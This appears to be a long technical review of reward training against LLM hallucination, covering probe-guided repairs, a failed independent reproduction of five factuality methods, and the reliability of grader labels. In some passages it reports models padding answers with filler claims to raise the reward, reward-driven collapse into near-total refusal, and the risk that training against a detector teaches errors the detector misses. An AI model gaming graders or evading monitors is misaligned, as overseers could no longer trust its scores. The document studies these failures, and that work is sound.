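In one of the three runs, the text contained 9.44 hallucinations per answer. The probes caught 5.23 of them, and the model successfully repaired 59.0% of those. The probes also flagged 0.97 true statements per answer, and the model altered all of them. The original Gemma's plain answers had 17.46 hallucinations on average, so the share remaining was

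(9.44 + 0.97 − 5.23 × 0.590) ÷ 17.46 = 0.42

which gives the 58% reduction. The other two runs gave 57% and 59%.

The same formula can be applied to the original Gemma with the same monitor and with repairs in the running text, which separates the effect of training from the effect of the probes. These are the results for the same run, per answer:

| Setup | Hallucinations in the text | True statements altered | Repaired | Errors remaining | Reduction |
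|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain answers | 17.46 | – | – | 17.46 | – |
| Original model, monitor and one repair attempt | 12.72 | 0.83 | 1.70 | 11.85 | 32% |
| Trained model, plain answers | 15.65 | – | – | 15.65 | 10% |
| Trained model, monitor and one repair attempt | 9.59 | 1.00 | 2.88 | 7.71 | 56% |
| Trained model, monitor and best of 32 repairs | 9.44 | 0.97 | 3.08 | 7.33 | 58% |

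More than half of the headline reduction does not require training. With one repair attempt per error, training raises the reduction from 32% to 56%, a substantial gain that removes about a third of the errors the original model leaves under the same monitoring. Making 32 repair attempts instead of one adds only two percentage points.

Prasad and colleagues divide the 58% reduction differently, into 10 points from the trained model's plain answers, 35 from placing repairs in the running text, and 13 from the repairs themselves. A user would get the 10 points by running the trained model without the probes. This gain is a side effect, because the reward scores only the repairs. When the researchers instead trained Gemma to imitate repairs from their labelled data, its plain answers had as many hallucinations as before. With the monitor and repairs in the text, that model reduced hallucinations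 by 39%, based on a single run.

The 35 points need more explanation, because a repair in the running text seems to prevent errors later in the answer even when the repair is bad. Only 22% of the original model's repairs in the run above succeeded, but interrupting its answers with them lowered the hallucinations in the text from 17.46 to 12.72. The blog post on *Features as Rewards* says that part of the benefit comes simply from interrupting the text, perhaps because the model no longer builds on a mistake it has just corrected, or because the interruptions make it more careful about facts in general. The second explanation seems more likely, because most of the repairs failed and Zhao and colleagues found that early errors in biographies had only a weak effect on later ones.

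If the repairs are stored separately and the text is left unchanged, the reduction falls to 31% for the trained model. The reduction is only about 6% for the original model, so training matters more in this setting.

The last 13 points include retractions as well as corrections. A successful retraction subtracts one error from the count, although the reader still sees the false statement before the model withdraws it. Some successful corrections are also less informative than "correction" suggests. In one answer, Gemma cited a nonexistent 2010 study by "Weinberg et al." on cancer cells. Its repair said that no such study existed and that numerous studies supported the general point. Gemini graded this as "Fixed", which is fair, but the repair doesn't give the reader a source.

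Other repairs went too far. Gemma invented a businessman named Sigmund Eisner and wrote that he was involved in *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case on taxing stock dividends. The repair withdrew the claim about the businessman but also cast doubt on whether the case existed. Gemini correctly marked this as a failure.

### Missed errors and side effects

The classification probe did very well in validation, with an AUC of 0.94, but its task was easier there because it received entity boundaries from Gemini and activations from the original model. In use, it relies on the localization probe's boundaries and the trained model's activations. With repairs in the running text, 85% of the entities it flagged were hallucinated, and it caught 56% of all hallucinations. On plain answers, the figures were 88% and 61%.

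44% of the hallucinations in the repaired answers never reached the repair stage. Of those that did, the trained model corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%, but mishandled the other 42%. Overall, it corrected or properly retracted about a third of the hallucinations.

Training also made the model less likely to keep true statements that the probes wrongly flagged. The original Gemma kept 29% to 44% of them, depending on the run, while the trained model kept almost none, because maintaining a claim always earned a reward of 0. The damage is limited because the probes flag only about one true statement per answer, and the formula already counts it. Less accurate probes would do much more harm.

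The trained model's plain answers contained 63.4 entities on average, almost the same as the original's 63.6, so its 10% reduction didn't come from making fewer claims. With repairs in the text, the average fell to 59.1, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to greater caution after the interruptions.

To check the quality of the writing, they had Gemini compare 999 pairs of plain answers from the two models. It preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9% of them, within the range expected by chance. Gemini's instructions covered factual accuracy as well as completeness, clarity and specificity. The result therefore suggests that training didn't make the answers worse overall, but also that a 10% reduction in hallucinations was too small to affect Gemini's choice. The comparison didn't include answers with repairs in the text, which the 58% figure is based on.

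In about 3% of those answers, a bad repair disrupted the rest of the text. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first made a successful correction but later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between describing the case and retracting what it had written. The researchers expect that a stronger model trained on text that contains repairs would avoid this.

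The model's general abilities changed little. Its score on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks moved by a point or less. But some of these tests were probably too crude to detect modest damage. The original Gemma scored only 23.3% on MATH, while Google reports 83.8%. The researchers suspect that differences in the prompts and in how the software extracted and scored answers explain the gap.

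The KL divergence between the trained and original models at each token measures the change more directly. On the original model's answers, it averaged 0.0166 for hallucinated entities and 0.0127 for supported ones. Training therefore changed the model's predictions somewhat more on hallucinated entities, though the values varied widely between answers.

### A shared grader

The 999 test prompts were new to the model and the probes, but their four subjects (biography, medicine, law and academic citations) also appear in the training set. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the entities and repairs used to train the probes. It also counted the hallucinations and graded the repairs in the test, using the same prompts and search tools. The probes may therefore have learned Gemini's mistakes, which the test wouldn't reveal.

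Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of the labels are consistent with each other "by construction". In response, they manually audited more than 500 randomly chosen examples, including ambiguous entities, citations and claims that depended on distant parts of an answer. They repeated each check with their own web searches and judged whether Gemini had marked a sensible piece of text and labelled it correctly. Such an audit can expose obvious faults in the labelling, and many studies of factuality rewards offer less. However, the researchers don't report how often they agreed with Gemini, so we can't tell from the audit how much Gemini's mistakes affect the results, including the 10% reduction in plain answers.

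### Later work on probes and rewards

Training against a detector may weaken it because a model can learn to make errors that the detector misses, as the LessWrong forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* warns. But Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes chose successful repairs equally well whether they read the trained model's activations or the original model's.

A student project at Stanford, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), had a very different result. It studied a model with half a billion parameters that had learned to solve arithmetic puzzles through reinforcement learning. A linear probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but when Yeung and Ramaswamy added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. They replicated the work with a model three times as large. Both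 models are much smaller than Gemma, and arithmetic is a different task, but the collapse shows that a probe can be accurate on existing answers and still fail as a reward.

One precaution is to combine the probe with a reward that doesn't depend on activations. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (October 2026) does this for a system that plans searches, selects evidence and writes an answer. A frozen critic estimates the risk of hallucination from the activity of the model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens. The reward combines a penalty based on this risk with a score for how closely the answer matches a reference answer. An answer with a low estimated risk would still lose reward if it didn't match the reference. This safeguard would be harder to use for biographies, because long factual answers rarely have a complete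 reference.

In Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026), Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues describe an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking in AI agents and use probes to detect it in real time.

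## The case that the reported gains are not established

The teams that designed the rewards reported the gains in the last two sections themselves. Each team chose its own starting model, test questions, grader and methods to compare against, and few of these choices match across papers. In October 2026, Pratuat Amatya, Vinay Setty and two colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first independent attempt to reproduce several of the methods. They trained models with FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they call FactGRPO. They first followed each paper's setup as closely as they could, then applied each of the five methods to the same starting model and compared the results on the same four tests. They could not fully reproduce any method's results, and on the shared tests almost none of the trained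 models beat the starting model.

### KnowRL and FAITH

KnowRL and FAITH train models on questions with one short answer, such as the year the Lenta Bridge opened.

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) reward the reasoning as well as the answer. Their model first imitates about 1,800 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, a stage they call a cold start, and then trains with GRPO. In the current version of the paper, a correct answer earns +2, a refusal +1 and a wrong answer −1. If the answer is wrong, each statement in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports adds a fifteenth of a point, up to a total of one point. A model that gave the wrong answer 1958 after nine supported statements about Varga would get −1 + 9/15 = −0.4. The correct format adds a point, and a faulty one subtracts one.

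The fact check seems to contribute little. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only for format answered 74% of questions wrongly. Adding the fact check raised the error rate to 81%. Adding the points for correct answers and refusals, without the fact check, lowered it to 61%, and combining all three lowered it to 58%.

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tell the model how well it knows each answer. Before training, the model answers every question six times. If at least one answer is right, the question counts as known, and if all six mean the same thing, the model counts as honest about it. A model that dates the bridge to 1964 once and to 1958 five times would know the answer but not be honest. The researchers add a description of this state to the prompt and train the model to give the reference answer. They then use PPO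 to reward correctness with one point and add a bonus or penalty of one or two points for the state. Going by the formula, every answer to the same question gets the same bonus, so their rewards differ only by correctness. Finally, another model corrects the answers using Wikipedia passages.

With Llama-3-8B, the share of known questions answered correctly was ten points higher, on average, than after ordinary imitation training. From their ablations, Dong and colleagues attribute 8.2 of those points to training with the state in the prompt, 1.2 to PPO and 0.6 to the final corrections, so most of the gain came before any reward was used.

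### Rebuilding each method in its own setup

The table compares the main published results with the rebuilt ones. Graders and test prompts often differ between the two columns, so the changes are more comparable than the absolute values.

| Method and measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography FActScore (ordinary pipeline → FLAME) | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME, win rate against the ordinary pipeline | 51.2% | 37.7% |
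| FactAlign, precision of the released Llama-3-8B model | 71.9% → 78.5% | 67.5% → 73.0% |
| FactAlign, F1@100 of a retrained Gemma-2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 42.8 → 40.1 |
| KnowRL, SimpleQA score of the released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO, AlpacaFact precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH, average gain from PPO | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

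FLAME claims that its training method makes biographies more accurate without making answers less helpful. Amatya and colleagues retrained its models at the full 70 billion parameters and confirmed the accuracy claim, but their gain was about half as large as the one FLAME reported. The model trained only to imitate ordinary answers scored 53.9, almost the same as FLAME's 54.2, so FLAME mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that helpfulness training causes.

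The second half of the claim failed, because a GPT-4 judge usually preferred the ordinary pipeline's answers. FLAME's developers never released their code or reward models, so the rebuilt version used a different fact checker and had the 70B model judge the helpfulness of its own answers. The test judge was also different, because OpenAI had retired the original. A single training run cannot show which of these substitutions matters.

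FactAlign did release a trained model, and Amatya and colleagues confirmed its gain. On 190 prompts, the model made 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with almost the same total number of claims. Its F1@100 was 2.68 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.2, and 3.1 points higher when the evidence came from Wikipedia instead of the web. The team graded both models in the same session because grading one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts had given scores 1.5 points apart.

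When FactAlign was retrained, Gemma-2B lost 2.6 points instead of gaining almost 25. Its answers became shorter but contained more claims per sentence, and the number of unsupported claims grew faster than the number of supported ones. The retraining probably failed because it left out the general preference data that FactAlign includes in its training. FactAlign's own experiment without that data also showed a loss, of 0.4 points. The general data therefore seems essential to the gain, which weakens the claim that the factuality labels produced it.

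The SimpleQA score in KnowRL's row almost tripled, but the number of correct answers fell. The score is the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly, so it excludes refusals. On 500 questions, the original model refused 10% and got nine right out of 449 attempts. The released KnowRL model refused 93% and got two right out of 35.

Ren and colleagues now report refusals, and the change in their table is smaller. Refusals on SimpleQA rose from 20% to 41% and wrong answers fell from 78% to 58%, while correct answers stayed at 1.7%. They count the refusals as a success on the grounds that the model has learned to recognize what it doesn't know. That is a reasonable goal, but a score that leaves out refusals can't show whether the model has reached it.

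Retraining KnowRL was also unstable. Two runs used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the rate in the paper, and two used the paper's rate without the cold start. All four ended up refusing at least about 97% of the training questions. With the paper's rate and the cold start, the model refused only 0.2%, but its reward settled at −0.64, compared with about −0.1 in the paper. Amatya and colleagues found a formatting error in the released code that more than halved the number of facts reaching the fact checker, but fixing it didn't prevent the collapse into refusals. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a similar collapse when a simple rule-based program, instead of a language model, judged the answers during training.

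The FactGRPO result weakens the case for rewards the most, because the original study had the strongest evidence that answers became both more precise and more detailed. In the rebuilt version, precision rose by one to three points and the number of supported claims fell by about a tenth. But the rebuilt experiment was much smaller: it ran for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, trained a small adapter instead of the whole model, and used two or three high-end processors instead of 40. The rebuilding team predicted before testing that the gain would fall far short of the published one.

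A tenth of the training produced very roughly a tenth of the gain, but the average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. These figures are not enough to predict what another 3,300 steps would have done.

FAITH's PPO stage helped on two of four question sets and hurt or had no effect on the other two. The rebuilt version used 10,000 of the 94,000 training prompts and skipped the final corrections because the materials for them were missing. Dong and colleagues were the only one of the five teams to reply before publication. They later supplied the data but had lost the settings for Llama-3.

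A larger discrepancy appears before PPO, where the rebuilt model averaged 56% precision and the published one 71%, although the two teams may not have counted the same questions as known. The rebuilt model also almost never refused, even on questions it had classified as unknown. This is unsurprising, because its supervised training examples always end in the reference answer and the bonus doesn't favor a refusal over a guess.

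### Five methods on one model

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with every method, using adapters of the same size. They tested the resulting models on FActScore's biography prompts, AlpacaFact, 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, many of which invite a popular misconception. VeriScore graded the long answers and GPT-4o graded the short ones. In the table, F1@K counts only claims that a language model judged relevant to the prompt, and K is 20 for biographies and 19 for AlpacaFact.

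| Model | Biography precision | Biography F1@20 | AlpacaFact precision | AlpacaFact F1@19 | SimpleQA correct | TruthfulQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.1% | .325 | 61.8% | .500 | 3.4% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | .324 | 62.1% | .492 | 3.2% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | .326 | 59.8% | .478 | 3.2% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | .291 | 58.2% | .500 | 3.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | .342 | 62.4% | .489 | 5.2% | 23.1% |
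| FAITH | 37.4% | .036 | 10.1% | .012 | 4.9% | 17.0% |

FAITH has the highest biography precision because it writes almost nothing. Its average biography is three words long and contains 0.4 supported claims. The relevance filter lowers the original model's precision to 28.3% but leaves FAITH's at 37.2%, because FAITH's biographies are too short to contain digressions. FAITH's lead then becomes statistically significant. On AlpacaFact, about seven in eight of its answers contain no claims and score zero. Without them, its precision would be 78.1% instead of 10.1%.

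The only other significant improvement is FactGRPO's gain of .017 in relevance-filtered F1@20 on biographies, and it depends on the choice of K. K came from the median number of claims in answers from an earlier set of models. Adding the final FactGRPO model to that set would raise K to 23, and the gain is no longer significant at that value.

Some changes for the worse were larger. KnowRL's precision on biographies fell by seven points. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO refused far less often, and its wrong answers rose from 154 to 534. Its correct answers rose from 34 to 52, which was not a significant gain. On TruthfulQA, it refused more often and its accuracy fell by 18 points.

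The biggest losses probably came from supervised training, not from the rewards. FactGRPO and FAITH both begin with a supervised stage, in which the model imitates prepared answers. After that stage alone, FactGRPO's TruthfulQA score had fallen from 41.6% to 23.6%, and FAITH's biographies had shrunk from 274 words to three. Across all the methods with a separate supervised stage, the reward or preference training that followed changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points. Changes this small could mean that the rewards don't work, or that there was too little training for them to work.

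### Filler claims and conflicting rewards

Amatya and colleagues use "filler claim" to mean a claim that is supported but irrelevant to the prompt. When they asked a FactGRPO model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it wrote that it had no information, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer received 0.93 from the precision term. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and received 0.67. Both answers come from a first run without the relevance term, but that term is worth only 0.1, so including it would not have outweighed the reward for the digressions.

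The reward tends to rise with the number of filler claims, which Amatya and colleagues describe as reward hacking. This is a weakness in the reward, and the original team had seen the same behavior in its early experiments. But the results don't show that training made filler more common. Among methods that wrote long answers, about 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. Judging by the average counts of supported and relevant claims, filler fell after training from 1.4 to 1.1 claims per biography and rose from 4.0 to 4.4 per AlpacaFact answer. The original model already padded its answers, and the padding raised its VeriScore.

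They also scored each model's answers with every method's reward, leaving out FAITH's one-word answers. FLAME's reward rated the original model above FLAME. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards gave their highest average to FLAME. FactGRPO's reward rated its own model far above the others, but only because all the other answers lacked the required format and got −1. FactAlign's reward was the only other one that rated its own model highest, by a small margin that did not come from formatting.

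This disagreement suggests that the rewards don't all measure the same quality, but it is weaker evidence that any particular reward is bad. To make the scores comparable, Amatya and colleagues divided three of the rewards by answer length, which the original methods don't do. FLAME's reward is already a proportion, so dividing it by length favors short answers. A model with little training may also score poorly on its own reward because it hasn't changed much.

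### How far the scores depend on the measurement

Several grading choices changed the scores more than the training did. The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on AlpacaFact for the models that wrote long answers. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the original model's biography F1@K from .44 to .33, more than six times FactGRPO's gain, but did not change the ranking of the methods. On TruthfulQA, replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the labels, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the rest.

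The source of evidence had the largest effect. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims that VeriScore had checked by web search, using the same model for the verdicts but passages from the person's Wikipedia article as evidence. Precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and from 35% to 14% for the original model. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly everything that Wikipedia did. Most of the drop therefore comes from details that the articles leave out, like Varga's evening classes.

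Switching the evidence from the web to Wikipedia also changed the ranking. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the original model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. The finding that FactGRPO doesn't improve biography precision is therefore fragile too, since it holds with web evidence but not with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia result isn't obviously the better one, because a model could score well by sticking to the kinds of facts that Wikipedia records.

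To check the automatic labels, two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing VeriScore's labels. They judged that 24 were not actually claims. For the rest, they agreed 78% of the time on whether web evidence supported the claim. Where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same label for 84% of the claims. Its label matched theirs for 97% of the claims it had marked as supported but only 65% of those it had marked as unsupported, so the precision scores it reports for the models are probably too low.

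These rates allow a rough correction. If they held for all the original model's biography claims, about 57% would be supported instead of 35%:

0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57

VeriScore would then accept about 60% of the supported claims and 2% of the others. If these rates were the same for every model, a true gain of ten points would appear as a gain of about six. The correction is only approximate, because the sample contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims and the calculation leaves out claims on which the annotators disagreed. Still, an error of this kind could hide a small gain, but not one of 20 points.

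The relevance labels had a similar bias. Annotators agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The filter discards many relevant claims, so the scores probably overstate the amount of filler.

### A failed reproduction under a small budget

The shared tests could detect a difference of .017 in F1@K, so they would almost certainly have detected gains as large as the published ones. The trained models were about as factual as the original by these measures. It is less clear whether those models were trained as the papers describe.

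The shared comparison departed from the published setup of several methods. FactGRPO had about a tenth of its published training. FLAME's supervised stage depends on a model imitating its own answers, but the 8-billion-parameter model in the comparison imitated answers from people and from Llama-2-70B, which could undo FLAME's intended benefit. Amatya and colleagues defend testing FAITH on biographies because its developers present it as a general method. But Dong and colleagues define their task as short answers to factual questions, so the one-word biographies show that FAITH doesn't extend to long answers, but are weak evidence of how well it does the task it was designed for.

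Every model in the shared comparison also came from a single run, so chance accounts for an unknown share of the differences. Larger models or full training might give different results. The study shows that these gains are hard to obtain from the published instructions, and that KnowRL's SimpleQA score was misleading regardless of the training budget. It doesn't show that factuality rewards fail, and the released FactAlign model shows that at least one of these methods works.

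Other researchers have retrained some of the same methods as rivals to their own. They have little reason to tune a rival carefully, so a good result from them carries some weight. *Only Say What You Know* includes a model trained with FactGRPO's approach and another trained with the binary reward from Chen and colleagues. These are the average F1@K scores, as percentages, on five long-form test sets:

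| Starting model | Before reward training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |

The Llama result is the most relevant, because it uses a model of the same family and size as the shared comparison and its scores rise on all five test sets, including from 48.2 to 55.0 on biographies. The Qwen results are much weaker. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the test score, so even the Llama gain might partly reflect VeriScore's biases.

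Chen and colleagues got much better results with their own VeriScore baseline on Qwen3-8B, even when a different model graded the test, though general answer quality fell. Dong and colleagues retrained FLAME's preference method on short questions. Average precision rose from 61.5% to 64.3% with Llama-3-8B but fell from 63.7% to 63.2% with Mistral-7B.

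## Are the reference labels accurate enough?

Both the reported gains from factuality rewards and the failures to reproduce those gains depend on a grader's labels. Researchers agree that some of these labels are wrong, and they have often measured how many. They have much less often checked whether the labels are equally accurate before and after training, which matters more for judging a reward.

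### Testing a grader with people and planted errors

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with crowdsourced annotators' labels for about 16,000 claims from biographies. The labels matched for 72% of the claims. The team then checked 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. Rechecking only the disagreements couldn't reveal mistakes that SAFE and the annotators shared.

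In one of two tests of the entity labels behind their probes, Obeso and colleagues had a person search the web for 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing Claude's labels. The person agreed with Claude on 84% of them, but with so few entities, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 71% to 92%. The test covered only entities that Claude had marked, so it couldn't measure how many errors Claude had overlooked.

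For the second test, they had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages in a conversational style and then insert subtle errors, such as a wrong date or a misattributed quotation. They recorded where each error was. In 100 of these texts, Claude found 729 of 904 planted errors, or 80.6%. It also gave a negative label to 15.8% of the entities it picked out for checking in the unaltered passages, which should all have been correct. Claude gave a negative label to every planted error it picked out, so the 175 it missed were ones it never picked out.

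These rates may make the labels look more accurate than they are, because facts from Wikipedia are easier to look up than the obscure details that models tend to invent. Obeso and colleagues also had a second model, Claude Opus 4, label 224 answers. Their probes scored about 0.01 higher in AUC against its labels than against the original ones. This suggests that the choice between the two graders matters little, but models from one company probably share many mistakes.

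Another kind of test adds errors in stages to see whether a grader's score falls as the answer gets worse. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a reference answer, and made five versions of each answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase, and each later version changed roughly another fifth of the facts. In one example, the date of the US Declaration of Independence changes from July 4 to August 5, then the year changes from 1776 to 1781, and by the last version the answer names Spain instead of Britain as the country the colonies broke away from.

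The graders that split answers into claims did best. Kendall's τ between the error level and their score was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that the score always fell as errors were added. For six models that judged each answer as a whole, τ ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. But all the graders were given the reference answer, so the test didn't measure how well they find evidence. The steps between error levels were also much larger than many differences that matter in practice. In *Features as Rewards*, for example, training lowered the share of hallucinated entities in plain answers by less than three percentage points.

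### What agreement statistics measure

Without an answer key, researchers usually report how often annotators agree. The raw percentage can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each mark 90% of a set of claims as supported. If they assigned their labels at random, they would still agree on 82% of the claims (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's κ subtracts this chance agreement:

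κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.50. If the two labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 91% would give a κ of 0.82. Krippendorff's α works in a similar way but starts from disagreement, and it can handle more than two annotators:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

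Both statistics are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the 300-claim audit from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the two annotators agreed 78% of the time, which corresponds to a κ of 0.50.

Experts can disagree just as much. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience label about 300 claims from AI answers to political questions. They were to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it. Their α was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51), while experts who classified the types of sources cited in the answers reached 0.83. If about a fifth of the labels were "false", an α of 0.39 would mean that two specialists agreed on roughly 80% of the claims.

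The specialists also recorded their reasons, which showed that they disagreed mostly about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and two people can read the same evidence and disagree on whether it justifies "most".

A low κ can also exaggerate a disagreement. To check their planted errors, Gharsallah and colleagues asked two evaluators to compare 80 pairs of altered answers, one written by a person and one by a model. The evaluators could prefer either answer, or judge both good or both bad. They chose the same option for 51% of the pairs, and chance alone would give 45%, so κ was only 0.11. But they preferred opposite answers for only two pairs. In most of the other disagreements, one evaluator had a preference and the other thought both answers were good.

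Neither κ nor α measures accuracy, since two annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

### Mistakes in the human labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in the benchmarks used to test graders. They collected 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Each item has a document, a statement, and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. To limit the manual checking, they first had four language models label every item. Two of the researchers then checked the items where at least one model disagreed with the human label and three automated judges approved that model's reasoning.

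Of the 344 items the researchers examined this way, the human label was wrong in 117 (6.7% of the full set), 159 (9.1%) had no clear answer, and the model was wrong in only 68. There are probably more wrong labels, because the researchers never saw those that all four models agreed with. They had already removed about 42% of the original items because the statements were too vague to verify.

After the corrections, the number of "supported" labels rose from 872 to 897, even though the researchers also removed ambiguous items. "Not supported" labels fell from 869 to 693. The original annotators therefore wrongly rejected statements more often than they wrongly accepted them. The cleanup also moved MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact verification, from second place to fifth in the ranking of graders.

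Expertise didn't solve the problem in a harder setting. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check research reports written by AI systems. Each specialist chose questions in an area where they had published, then picked the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers, and four-fifths of these tests contained a planted error. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

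The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Planted errors made up 80% of those claims, so rejecting every claim would have scored higher. The specialists caught between 51% of the errors, if they judged every sound claim correctly, and 76%, if they misjudged every sound claim.

Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of review. In each round, they compared the existing label with an AI verifier's conflicting verdict and saw the evidence for both. Some of the improvement presumably came from the verifiers, which got stronger each round. Still, the result suggests that people are much better at choosing between two verdicts with evidence than at checking a difficult claim from scratch. Claims about a bridge engineer's life should be easier to check than claims from technical research, so 60.8% probably underestimates people's accuracy on biographies.

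Disagreement with a human label therefore doesn't always mean that an automatic grader made a mistake. In *NewsBench*, senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI grader had called false and the specialists had called true. In 60% of these cases, the grader was right or had found a real problem. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

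### Why labels go wrong

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate three sources of error in a label:

label = truth + difficulty of the item + lasting traits of the annotator + momentary slips

Asking the same annotator twice can catch random mistakes, but not consistent ones. It can catch the mistake when someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is marks that claim false because they are tired. It can't help when a person without medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D every time they see it. The same should apply to automatic graders. *Features as Rewards* has Gemini label every entity twice, which removes some of its random errors but none of the mistakes it makes consistently.

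The most common problem is probably missing evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information circulated on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against up to ten pages from approved websites. The evidence supported 48.6% of the claims and refuted 13.1%. It was insufficient to decide another 29.2%, although almost every claim had candidate pages. The rest were opinions or other uncheckable statements. A grader with only two labels would label both the refuted and undecided claims "unsupported", even though the evidence contradicted fewer than a third of them.

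Sources also go out of date. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, for example whether an app exists for a device. If an answer calls the Lenta Bridge the longest in its county, an old guidebook may support the claim even though a recent news story refutes it. Annotators need to know which date to judge by, so Niwa and colleagues gave every label a reference date.

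Many of the ambiguous items that Seo and colleagues found had vague or incomplete wording. In 38%, the document left out a necessary detail or referred to it only indirectly, and in 30% the wording had more than one reasonable reading. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge. In one of these, the document and the statement use "United" and "Red Devils", apparently both for the football club Manchester United. An annotator who doesn't know both names would reject the statement. Most of the remaining items involved rounding or numerical precision.

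Human annotators also get tired, especially since a single research claim can take hours to verify and a report can contain hundreds. Much of the work is finding the evidence. When Niwa and colleagues checked their annotations, two additional annotators relabelled 50 claims, and both of their labels matched the original for 94% of the claims. But they received the passage that the first annotators had used, so they only had to interpret it. The person who checked Claude's labels had to search for evidence, which may be one reason agreement was lower there.

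Automatic graders are trained on much of the same text as the models they grade. If many websites wrongly say that the Lenta Bridge opened in 1958, the model may repeat the error and the grader may accept it. Searching the web wouldn't help if the search returned those same websites.

A grader's verdict can also depend on a claim's wording instead of its content. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five graders on 11 datasets of human-labeled claims. The graders often accepted unsupported claims that copied phrases from the source document and rejected supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source. This is a particular concern when graders supply rewards, because training can change a model's style and so change how often the grader misjudges its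 claims.

### How grader errors affect a measured gain

Two rates describe a grader's mistakes. Its recall is the share of hallucinations that it flags (a different quantity from the recall in F1@K), and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound entities that it flags. The hallucination rate it reports is

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Averaged over three runs of the probe-reward experiment in *Features as Rewards*, Gemini flagged 17.5 of 63.6 entities per answer (27.6%) before training. In the trained model's plain answers, it flagged 15.8 of 63.4 (24.9%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, given 999 prompts and about 63 entities per answer, but it could be due to a change in Gemini's grading errors.

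Gemini's own error rates are unknown, so this example borrows Claude's from the planted-error test: a recall of 80.6% and a false-alarm rate of 15.8%. Solving the equation for the true rate gives

(0.276 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158) = 18.2% before training

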